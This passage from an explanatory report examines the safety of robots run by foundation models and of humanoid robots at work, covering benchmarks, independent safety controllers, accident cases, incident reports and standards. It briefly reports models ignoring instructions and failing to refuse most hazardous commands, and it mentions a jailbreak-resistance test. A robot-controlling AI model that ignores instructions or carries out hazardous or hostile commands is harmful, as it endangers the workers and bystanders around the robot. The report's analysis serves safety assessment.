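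Foundation models most clearly break the assumption that a robot's behaviour changes only when someone reprograms it. A new instruction changes it, and a new object or a knocked camera may too. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness study of vision-language-action models, found that success on simulated table-top tasks fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position were among the most damaging. Rewording the instruction made little difference, partly because the models often ignored instructions. Newer models may be more robust, but a plant can't tell from a high score on the unmodified scenes.

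Retraining has become easy too. Google's smaller On-Device 2 model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A shift leader who records new examples to retrain a robot may also change how it moves in old tasks, without writing any code. In the model card for its on-device model, Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in training.

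The essay *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* points out that good results on one robot do not qualify another, even when the same model controls both. One version of Gemini Robotics 2, for example, controls an Apollo 2 with either of two kinds of hand, as well as a fixed platform with two arms. Under the 2025 robot standard, each application is assessed separately, so all three machines have to qualify individually.

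Finally, a conventional robot doesn't need to understand the scene. A fixture holds each part in the same place, and a fence keeps people out, so the arm never has to distinguish a man from a box of peppers. Without the fixture and the fence, safety depends on recognition. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early error can stay hidden until a later contact exposes it. For example, a robot that picks up the wrong bottle may carry it safely and cause harm only when it pours the contents.

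### Success rates and jams

Google's own results for Gemini Robotics 2, which Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* summarises, vary widely between tasks.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | From a table | 68.4% |
| | From the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
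| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two fixed arms with grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

A bulb is much easier to unscrew than to screw in, probably because the robot doesn't have to align the thread. Small differences like this make it hard to guess a success rate from a demonstration of a similar task.

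The 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz is far better, but one failure in 25 is still a lot for a production line. At that rate, a robot making 600 picks in a shift would fail 24 times, twice as often as the cell that lost 66 minutes of production to lockouts for 12 jams. If the robot recovers from three-quarters of its failures without help, a person has to deal with the other six. The number of entries therefore depends as much on recovery as on the success rate, and a safety engineer needs companies to report both.

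These rates are improving quickly. In the *Inspect Robots* tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. At a success rate of 99.6%, the same robot would fail only two or three times a shift, so a worker might have little reason to skip the lockout.

A success rate doesn't measure many things a factory needs, such as fast responses, tolerance of dirty sensors and records that an auditor can check. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, drew up 149 such criteria and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements, using conservative rules that the researchers validated against experts. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in one area and poorly elsewhere.

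The conservative scoring method probably counts some abilities as missing only because nobody had written about them, so the models may be more ready than their scores suggest. The unevenness across abilities is harder to dismiss, because a plant can't make up for slow responses with excellent instruction-following.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Google DeepMind has built a series of tests, named after Isaac Asimov, of whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first. Researchers took 338,265 injury cases from American emergency departments in 2023 and used a language model to turn them into questions about which actions would make an injury more or less likely.

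Real injuries are a better starting point than invented ones. But this database mainly tracks injuries involving consumer products, so it contains many more falls from ladders than cases of people crushed between a robot and a steel pole. A model could do very well on it and fail to recognise the dangers in a robot cell.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces the second version, which draws on the industrial robot standards and adds video and rules for particular robots, such as limits on force. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, every major model violated these constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which are all now well over a year old.

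The test concentrates on difficult cases, while a real robot mostly handles easy ones, so the 30% is not an accident rate. The result is still far from the reliability engineers expect of a gate switch.

To keep people safe, a model has to recognize a hazard and then output a different action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests from 2024 and 2025 in simulated homes. In one with 450 hazardous tasks, models refused only 5 to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models with strong perception refused almost none. Telling models to reason about safety step by step helped in a third test, but they then completed fewer tasks, so a plant manager with a quota might well switch such reasoning off.

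Newer tests examine actions more closely. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google released with Gemini Robotics 2, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that measure only rule-following or yes-or-no judgements. It introduces 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a sequence of events, along with 40,000 examples for training models to respond more safely.

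In its most recent figures, from November, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of hostile commands, compared with 82% for ER 2. EconoTimes points out that Google did not identify the higher figure as a score on its new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test, and that the test doesn't measure robot safety in general. Hostile commands played no part in the crushing accidents on record.

All these tests share a limit that *ARC* describes. They evaluate a model under test conditions, but a safety assessment has to establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concedes that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet.

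### Overruling the model

Developers usually address these worries by placing a conventional safety controller underneath the model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts protective stops, permissions, and hard limits on force and speed in the layers below the model, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone. The controller is the same kind of separate system that supervises a fixed program, and it stops the arm at a limit whatever the model outputs.

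The controller can be much faster than the model. Suppose a chunk contains 25 movements and the robot carries out 50 a second. If someone steps in just after the camera takes a picture, the arm may continue for half a second before the model processes another one. In the earlier separation example, a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds needed 0.89 metres between itself and a person. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the person walks 1.28 metres and the robot travels 0.65 metres before it stops, so the required distance rises to 1.93 metres. The circle around the robot then covers almost five times as much floor. A laser scanner wired to the safety controller avoids this delay because it doesn't have to wait for the model.

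But the controller can check only what it measures. If a robot carries a full cup past a worker at 0.2 metres per second, the arm's speed, position and force are the same whether the cup holds water or acid. An engineer could forbid the robot to tilt any cup near people, but then it couldn't pour anyone a drink. The model might identify the contents from a label, if the cup has one and it faces the camera. The most reliable solution may be to keep acid out of the robot's reach.

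Stopping can also be the wrong response. If the controller halts the arm while it is pouring acid, the acid keeps flowing. Even when a robot halts far from any person, someone has to investigate. A model that often runs into its limits will cause many such halts, which gives managers a reason to raise the limits.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together hard to get through. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. If the action model and the reasoning model use the same camera, a splash of oil on the lens can defeat both. The physical safeguards need their own sensors to be independent of the models.

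### A stop that a model triggers

A model can also signal a robot to stop. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) described a model that could trigger low-level systems such as collision avoidance. ER 2 goes further by halting the robot when a person comes close and resuming only when the space is empty again, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Parada calls this ability a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. But the standards also require evidence of how reliably the stop works, which a good benchmark result does not provide. Whether the stop counts as a safety function depends on the rest of the installation. The model is a backup if a certified scanner would stop the robot anyway, but it performs a safety function if people approach the robot because they trust the model to stop it, even if the documentation doesn't call it one.

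How ER 2 restarts matters as much as how it stops, because it resumes in the same way as the driverless forklift in Washington State. A humanoid's camera has blind spots too, perhaps behind its own arm or below a table, and the scene may look empty when a worker is crouching there.

### Three million hours

Before a learned model could perform a safety function alone, someone would have to show that it fails rarely enough. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A formal proof can show that a controller keeps an arm out of a given zone, but only on the assumption that the system has located the person correctly, which is the part in doubt. Benchmarks provide empirical evidence only for the cases they contain, so statistical evidence is the remaining option.

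Suppose a model runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below three failures per thousand hours. The table gives the failure-free time needed to show that the rate is probably below the upper limit of each performance level.

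| Performance level | Rate to stay below, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 robots running nonstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 42 days |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |

A protective stop usually needs level d, which means three million hours of testing. One failure during the testing raises the total to about 4.7 million hours. A fleet of a thousand robots would be large but possible.

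Updates are a bigger obstacle. A new version may fail where the old one did not, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each update. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July and version 2.5 on 10 November, 103 days later. A thousand robots that started on 30 July would still have needed three more weeks when version 2.5 was announced.

The hours also have to include the situations that the safety function is meant to handle. A function that stops the robot for a person is tested only when a person approaches. If this happens once a day, three million hours contain 125,000 approaches, which is useful evidence, whereas the same number of hours in an empty hall would provide none. Simulation can supply the hours cheaply, but it measures how often the model fails in the simulator, which may differ from how often it fails on a real robot.

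Engineers don't have to run a complete conventional safety device for three million hours, because they can calculate its failure rate from known data about its parts. They also add a second channel in case one part breaks. Neither method works well for a model. A relay wears out at a more or less random time, but a model that misses a person in grey overalls against a grey floor will tend to miss that person every time, and a second copy of the model would have the same weakness. The model's failure rate also depends on how often workers wear grey, so a rate from one plant may not apply to another.

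These objections apply to a model that performs a safety function on its own. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify a model that can add a stop but never cancel one. If the model detects even half of the people the scanner misses, fewer people get hurt. The main condition is that nobody removes the scanner because the model seems to work so well.

### The European rules

European law already covers learned safety components. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

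Under the regulation, manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves. But an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that have systems with such behaviour built in to perform safety functions. For these machines, the independent assessment covers only the built-in system.

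A foundation model that only chooses where to put the cartons falls outside this category as long as conventional equipment performs the safety functions. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep the model separate from those functions, which is probably good, but it may also discourage them from adding a learned person detector that would have improved safety. The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a system that keeps learning after its sale, but a manufacturer might claim that a model with frozen parameters doesn't evolve.

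Other requirements apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour more generally. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. An enforced limit on the arm's position can keep it within its movement space, but the task is harder to define for a robot marketed as able to take almost any request from the customer.

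### Therac-25

The best-known accidents caused by replacing hardware safeguards with software involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that the Canadian company AECL built in the early 1980s. It treated cancer patients with either a weak electron beam or a far stronger one that a metal target converted into X-rays. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in place. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on its software.

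Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found that two of the accidents happened after an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. The software applied the correction to some of the machine's settings but not to others.

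The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault, but its hardware interlocks had caught the error each time, and the only visible result was a blown fuse. The machine's good record had therefore made the software look safe. A plant could make the same mistake with a foundation model that has worked for two years behind a certified scanner. Before removing the scanner, the plant should check how often it had to stop the robot.

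In its safety analysis, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. The machine halted so often, with such cryptic messages, that operators had learned to press a key to continue. One operator did this after the first overdose and gave the patient a second.

The comparison with the Therac-25 is limited because most designs for model-controlled robots include an independent system that can overrule the software, and the Therac-25 had none. Its accidents still show what can happen if someone later removes that system as an unnecessary expense.

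### A second movement after a collision

A more recent accident involved learned perception. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after such a collision. It dragged her about six metres before it stopped again, with her still underneath.

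Pulling over, which is sensible after a minor bump, caused much of the harm here because the software had not correctly identified where the woman was. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate found that one of the cameras had her legs in view the whole time. The system failed to interpret the sensor data it already had, so more sensors would not have helped.

A machine should not always stay still after touching someone. Staying still would have spared this woman the dragging, and Cruise changed its software in that direction, but the die-cast operator in 1984 died because a stalled robot kept pressing on his chest. A force sensor registers contact in both cases, but its reading doesn't show whether moving will free the person or injure them further. With a light arm, an integrator can often solve this by having the robot stop and then go limp, so that the person can push it away.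 Going limp would not be harmless with a heavy machine or one holding up a load.

### Accidents that recognition could prevent

Better recognition would have fixed the problem in the Cruise accident. It might also have prevented the two recent deaths in which a colleague reset a robot with someone still inside its cell. At the Ottogi plant, for example, a model that counted two people entering the cell and only one leaving could have blocked the restart.

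Models might also detect things that no scanner can, such as a technician climbing over a wall instead of using the door, or someone entering without putting a lock on the switch.

Driverless cars provide some evidence that this can work outside a laboratory. Waymo, a competitor of Cruise, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with that of people in the same cities, and found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own staff led the study, but the difference is too large to dismiss. However, human drivers are often tired or distracted, so they are easier to improve on than the fence and lock that a model would have to outperform in a robot cell.

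Learned recognition should therefore help most where workers' safety now depends on someone's memory or attention, as it does at the reset button. Suppose a worker who looks into the cell before pressing the button misses one in 100 people inside, and a camera system misses one in 20. If they miss people independently, together they miss one in 2,000. But if the worker comes to trust the camera and stops looking, the camera alone misses one in 20, five times as many as the worker missed before it was installed.

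## Humanoid robots at work, 2025 to 2026

When someone cuts the power to a fixed robot arm, brakes hold its joints and bolts hold its base to the floor. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it can fall on someone beside it. Brakes on its joints would not solve this, because a robot that went stiff in mid-step would still topple.

Lockout and the category 0 stop both assume that a machine is safer without power. This assumption fails for a dynamically stable robot, which needs active control to stay upright and may fall without power. A safety controller that overrules a foundation model is also less effective on such a robot, because the controller's last resort is usually to cut the power.

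### The energy of a fall

A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases this much energy:

E = mgh = 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

A brief impact on the chest at the contact limit of 280 newtons stores about 1.6 joules in the compressed flesh (F²/2k, with the chest stiffness given earlier). The fall releases about 300 times as much energy. Making the robot lighter can't bring the fall within the limit, since the robot would have to weigh about 200 grams to release only 1.6 joules over the same distance.

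Only part of the energy would reach a person, and the amount depends on how far the robot has tipped when it hits them. If it tips over like a stiff pole 1.6 metres tall, it has released 470 × (1 − cos θ) joules after tilting by an angle θ.

| Tilt | Position of the robot's head | Who might be there | Energy released so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 1.4 m high, 0.8 m from its feet | Someone standing | 63 J |
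| 60° | 0.8 m high, 1.4 m from its feet | Someone crouching | 235 J |
| 90° | On the floor, 1.6 m from its feet | Someone lying down | 470 J |

A technician crouching to pick up a dropped part could therefore receive a much harder blow than a colleague standing next to the robot. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land closer to its feet, and its frame and the floor would absorb much of the energy. But even a tenth of the 63 joules, delivered to a standing person's chest, would be four times the limit. The contact limits are set well below the level of serious injury, so a fall that exceeds them would not necessarily maim someone.

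*Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, an article on the trade site Robot Today, adds that a falling robot drops whatever it is carrying and that the impact may damage its lithium battery and start a fire.

### Stopping without falling

One alternative is a category 2 stop, in which the robot stops and stands with its power on. Its motors keep making small corrections, and it may take a step if someone bumps into it, so a technician could not safely reach into its knee joint.

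A better option is for the robot to kneel or sit down under power and then switch its motors off. Once seated, it has a much shorter distance to fall, and someone can lock it out. But sitting down takes time, and the motors, battery, sensors and balance software all have to work until the robot reaches the floor. Suppose it needs 12 leg motors to sit safely, and each drive fails once in ten million hours. Together they fail 1.2 times per million hours, which is too often for performance level d even without counting the other parts. A robot might still manage to sit with one weak ankle, though. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that tolerate hardware faults and falls among current research trends.

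Wheels prevent most falls caused by a loss of power, provided the base is wide enough to keep the robot upright. A robot that balances on two wheels still falls over, as a walking robot does. Most factory floors are flat, so many plants would lose little by choosing a wheeled base.

Lower mass also reduces the energy of a fall. The G1, from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, while the company's H2 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms (Ngo, 2025, *China’s Unitree 1.8m humanoid robot knocks out rival bot in boxing bout*). If each robot's centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the G1 releases about 220 joules and the H2 about 620.

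Keeping people away from the robot protects them best. They have to stay farther away than the robot's height, with extra distance for outstretched arms and for anyone walking towards it. This takes up a lot of floor space and removes much of the reason for building a robot that fits into spaces made for people.

Repairs need a separate solution because a technician may have to test the legs while they have power. Laboratories often hang the robot from a frame, which prevents a fall but not other movements. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians. The cause of this accident is not established, but balance software designed for a robot standing on the ground might react badly when its feet are in the air.

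### Digit 5

Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. Earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves.

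The reason for removing the barriers is much the same as for light arms. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse can't put each of 150 robots in its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

A robot that stops won't walk into anyone, but it can still fall if its power fails. Sitting down keeps it from falling far, but the robot may need more time to sit than a person needs to walk up to it. Digit 5 can also carry up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms), a load that would release about 220 joules if it dropped one metre.

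A learned model also seems to help keep Digit upright. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains that Agility used NVIDIA's simulation software to develop the robot's whole-body control. A humanoid's safety controller can command the robot to sit, but the robot has to stay balanced on the way down. If a learned model does the balancing, the emergency response depends on that model. Agility may use a simpler controller for sitting, which would be important for a customer to confirm.

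Agility Robotics appears to take the problem seriously. In *Built for the Real World*, the company promises to measure how well its AI models perform, identify why they fail, and watch for models that get worse after deployment. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Agility was the first company to include parts of Halos, NVIDIA's robot safety system, in its own safety system. NVIDIA also offers an inspection laboratory to help its partners prepare for certification, but this preparation does not mean they are certified.

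The first Digit 5 units were due to reach customers in December 2026, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. Agility plans a wider launch after gathering operational and safety data, so the first customers' workers will be beside the robot while the company collects that data.

### What 65,000 hours could show

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Claims Journal does not report whether the robots injured anyone. If they injured nobody, then by the 3/n rule the injury rate is probably below 3/65,000 per hour, which is about 5 per 100,000 hours, or one injury in two and a half years of continuous operation. A safety function that failed dangerously at that rate would be in performance level a, the lowest. Showing level d in the same way would take 46 times as many hours.

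A record with no injuries would still make it unlikely that the robots injure someone every few thousand hours in the conditions where they have worked. But those hours come from earlier models, which worked behind barriers where few people could approach them. They therefore provide little evidence about whether Digit 5, which has new legs and sensors, detects a person and sits down in time.

The record is also too short to show much about deaths. The 65,000 hours equal about seven years of one robot working around the clock. The American rate is roughly one death per 100,000 robot-years, so even a robot a thousand times as dangerous would probably not have killed anyone in that time.

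The same hours could be much more informative about falls, because barriers don't prevent them. If the robots fell 65 times, or once every 1,000 hours, a warehouse with 150 of them working 20 hours a day would average three falls a day. Agility presumably knows the real number, and publishing it would help customers more than publishing the total hours.

### A kick during a test

In September 2026, a video from China showed a humanoid robot kicking a remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and reports that it was supposed to copy human movements. The Greek news site iefimerida (2026) attributes the robot to Unitree and reports that it nearly hit the engineer in the face. Organiser's *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety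 concerns in China* (2026) describes the robot as attacking its engineer, which implies an intention that nobody has shown.

The news reports about this viral video are short and disagree on who made the robot. They do not establish whether the kick came from a person's command, a fixed program or a learned model. The engineer was testing the robot, so the kick happened during non-routine work.

If the engineer was relying on the remote control to stop the robot, the kick removed it when it was needed. Whoever holds the stop control should therefore stand farther away than the robot can kick or fall. A second person with another stop control would also help.

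In an earlier case, from December 2025, it is clearer who was in control. A Unitree G1 was copying the martial arts moves of an engineer in a motion-capture suit. *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) reports that the robot copied a kick while both were facing the same direction and struck the engineer in the groin. Notebookcheck reports that the robot had missed a turn. In both accounts, the robot was copying the engineer's kick.

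Yet the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classifies the kick as an AI malfunction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. AI software writes the monitor's summaries from press reports. The monitor is useful for finding incidents, but a researcher who counted its entries as failures of AI judgement would wrongly include this one.

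### Incidents at public shows

Most of the other reported injuries, including the most serious, happened in front of an audience. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a museum in Xiangyang, and that she lost four teeth. Her family settled with the museum's operator.

| Date and place | What happened | What was in control | Was anyone intervening? | Source |
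| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025, festival in Tianjin | A Unitree H1 lurched at a spectator who had held out a hand | Unclear; reports blamed a programming or sensor error | No | OECD, AI-written summary |
| Early 2026, show in Chengdu | A robot collided with an elderly spectator and injured them | Unclear | No | OECD, AI-written summary |
| March 2026, shopping mall in Shaanxi | A dancing robot hit a child in the face and continued its routine | Apparently a fixed program | No | OECD, AI-written summary |
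| April 2026, university event in Xi'an | A dancing robot grabbed a student, who was unhurt | A fixed program; reports blamed interference from drone signals | No | OECD, AI-written summary |
| June 2026, scenic area in Xinjiang | A robot, probably a Unitree G1, kicked a boy in the stomach | Apparently a fixed program | No | AI Incident Database, based on a video and press reports |
| August 2026, preparations for events in Beijing | Several robots lost control, and some hit barriers | Autonomous running in at least one case | Unclear | OECD, AI-written summary |
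| Reported August 2026, museum in Xiangyang | A robot kicked a girl in the face | Unclear, during a martial arts show | No | OECD, AI-written summary |

A humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a public demonstration in Xinjiang. He had leaned in close to watch, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), and was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers considered the robot to be working as intended. If so, it was performing a programmed routine close to children without clear barriers, and a fence would have prevented the accident.

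Estimates of how hard the robot kicks are unreliable. Lim puts the force at about 100 newtons, while Prada gives the torque of its joints as more than 100 newton metres. These may be the same number with the units confused. With a torque of 100 newton metres at the hip, a foot 0.7 metres away would push with about 140 newtons, and a swinging leg could hit much harder. Even an accurate figure would be hard to compare with the contact limits, because the pain experiments behind the pressure limits tested only adults.

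In these reports, falls have hurt fewer people than kicks and blows. Malayil's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China* reports that a G1 lost its balance during a performance earlier in 2026 and injured a nearby man's nose. This may be the same accident as the one in Chengdu.

None of these reports establishes that a foundation model chose the movement that hurt someone. Nearly all the people at risk in them were spectators, whereas industrial arms have mostly hurt people who were clearing faults or doing maintenance. This is probably because audiences film what happens, while an injury to a warehouse technician who pinches a hand in a robot's hip is unlikely to be filmed and widely shared.

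The reports can't support an injury rate either. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree alone shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) puts worldwide installations that year at about 16,000. Four or five reported injuries in 2026 would be roughly one for every 3,000 to 4,000 robots. The early Swedish surveys found one or more a year for every hundred industrial robots. The difference is much more likely to mean that most injuries from humanoids go unreported than that humanoids are 30 times safer.

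### The Figure lawsuit

The most detailed claims about a workplace come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

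Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the company had no formal safety procedures or incident-reporting system when Gruendel arrived. In an impact test in July 2025, a robot allegedly hit with 20 times the force that causes pain and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. On another occasion, a robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (six millimetres) deep in the steel door.

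Gruendel also alleges that Figure largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop and that someone had a safety feature removed because of how it looked. Figure told CNBC that it had fired him for poor performance and that it would discredit his claims in court.

These are one side's allegations in an employment dispute, and Gruendel has a financial interest in them. But several are specific enough to check. Figure would have test data if the impact test took place, and colleagues would probably remember the refrigerator. Gizmodo's account doesn't establish whether a model, a fixed program or a remote operator was controlling the robot when it threw the punch, or whether the employee was working on the robot at the time.

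If incident reports are missing, as alleged, that may matter more than the punch. A company that doesn't record near misses can't learn from them, and it can truthfully say it has no record of any even when they have occurred.

### Who is now within reach

A humanoid without a fence has more people within reach than the technicians and operators who enter a robot cell.

Technicians still have the most dangerous work. They may have to approach a robot that has fallen in an aisle without knowing whether its motors still have power or whether it is about to stand up. The robot needs a lockable switch that they can reach without leaning over its limbs.

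Remote operators are at risk if they stand near the robot, as the engineer in the motion-capture suit did. But standing close lets them see what the robot is doing. An operator in another room is safe from its kicks but may not see a colleague walk up behind the robot.

Bystanders have no training and may not know that the robot can't detect them. Children are at particular risk, since a kick at the height of an adult's thigh can hit a small child in the face. Nisevic and Ge point out that liability is also hard to determine when a bystander is hurt, because the operator, the manufacturer and the software developers may all have contributed.

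Homes have no lockout procedures, and people there sleep, drink, and leave toys on the floor. Gruendel alleges in his complaint that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, asked him in early 2025 what it would take to put the company's robots in homes. Diez believes robots will reach homes by way of industry. Industrial experience would help engineers reduce falls, but a robot's work among trained adults in a warehouse provides almost no evidence about how it would behave around a toddler.

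### Will people weaken the protection?

A robot that sits down whenever someone walks past will annoy the people who depend on its output, especially if the aisle is busy or the robot has little spare time.

Digit 5 works for 90 minutes on a battery and recharges in nine minutes, so it can work for at most 21.8 hours a day. eWeek reports that some customers want a single robot to cover three shifts, and its headline gives a target of 20 hours a day. That target leaves about 109 minutes a day for all other interruptions. If the robot took 20 seconds to sit down, wait and stand up again, 327 interruptions would use up that time. That is about one every four minutes, and a busy warehouse aisle could easily have more.

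At a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina, by contrast, a Digit loads parts into an industrial washer faster than the washer can process them, according to Diez. Short stops there barely delay production, so nobody has much reason to prevent them.

Where stops reduce output, some users will probably try to avoid them, as they do with other machines that interrupt their work. They could shorten the distance at which the robot reacts, cover a sensor, or set the robot to stop without sitting down. No survey yet shows how often people do this to humanoids. A manufacturer can reduce the temptation by making the robot slow down first and sit only if someone keeps approaching, and a plant can route it away from the busiest aisles. Both the manufacturer and the plant should record how often the robot stops and how many of those stops were unnecessary, because a sudden drop in stops may mean someone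 has changed a setting.

### Standards for robots that can fall

In 2025, standards bodies proposed an international standard for these robots because none existed. According to the reasoning published by MTA, a British manufacturing association, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, the main industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial sites.

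| Document | Status | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial robots that need active control to balance |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Final draft in June 2026 | Service robots in personal and commercial use |
| R15.108, United States | Voluntary technical report | Hazards of legged and balancing robots |
| HEIS 2026, China | Released 28 February 2026 | Humanoids and their AI, from components to applications |

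A committee draft still has to pass further rounds of comment and voting, and ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* would leave large gaps even when finished. It will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, and a second part will have to cover how companies install and use the robots. The standard would therefore not cover the kicks in Xinjiang and Xiangyang, and it probably would not cover the kick that the engineer in the motion-capture suit brought on himself.

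ISO's revised standard, *Safety requirements for service robots*, may cover some of these cases. It applies to professional and commercial uses and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. A museum show could plausibly count as a commercial use, but the standard would help only if the organiser followed it.

According to Robot Today, more than 120 organisations helped to develop China's framework, and one of its six parts deals with safety and ethics. The framework also grades a robot's intelligence on a five-level scale, and the grade stays with the robot wherever it works. Buyers can compare these grades more easily than separate assessments of each application. But a grade could mislead them as the label "collaborative robot" did, because a highly intelligent robot still falls when it loses power.

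American regulators are at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026, NIOSH asked the public for information about humanoid robots at work, with comments due by 22 February 2027. The notice contains eight questions and proposes no new rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). NIOSH asks which hazards deserve the most attention, how the risks compare with those of other robots, and which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic working conditions. It says experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer these questions.

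Manufacturers could answer part of the question about tests by reporting from their own logs how many times their robots fall per thousand hours, how often someone was close enough for the robot to hit them, and whether a program, a person or a model was in control at the time.

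## Failures that spread across a fleet of robots

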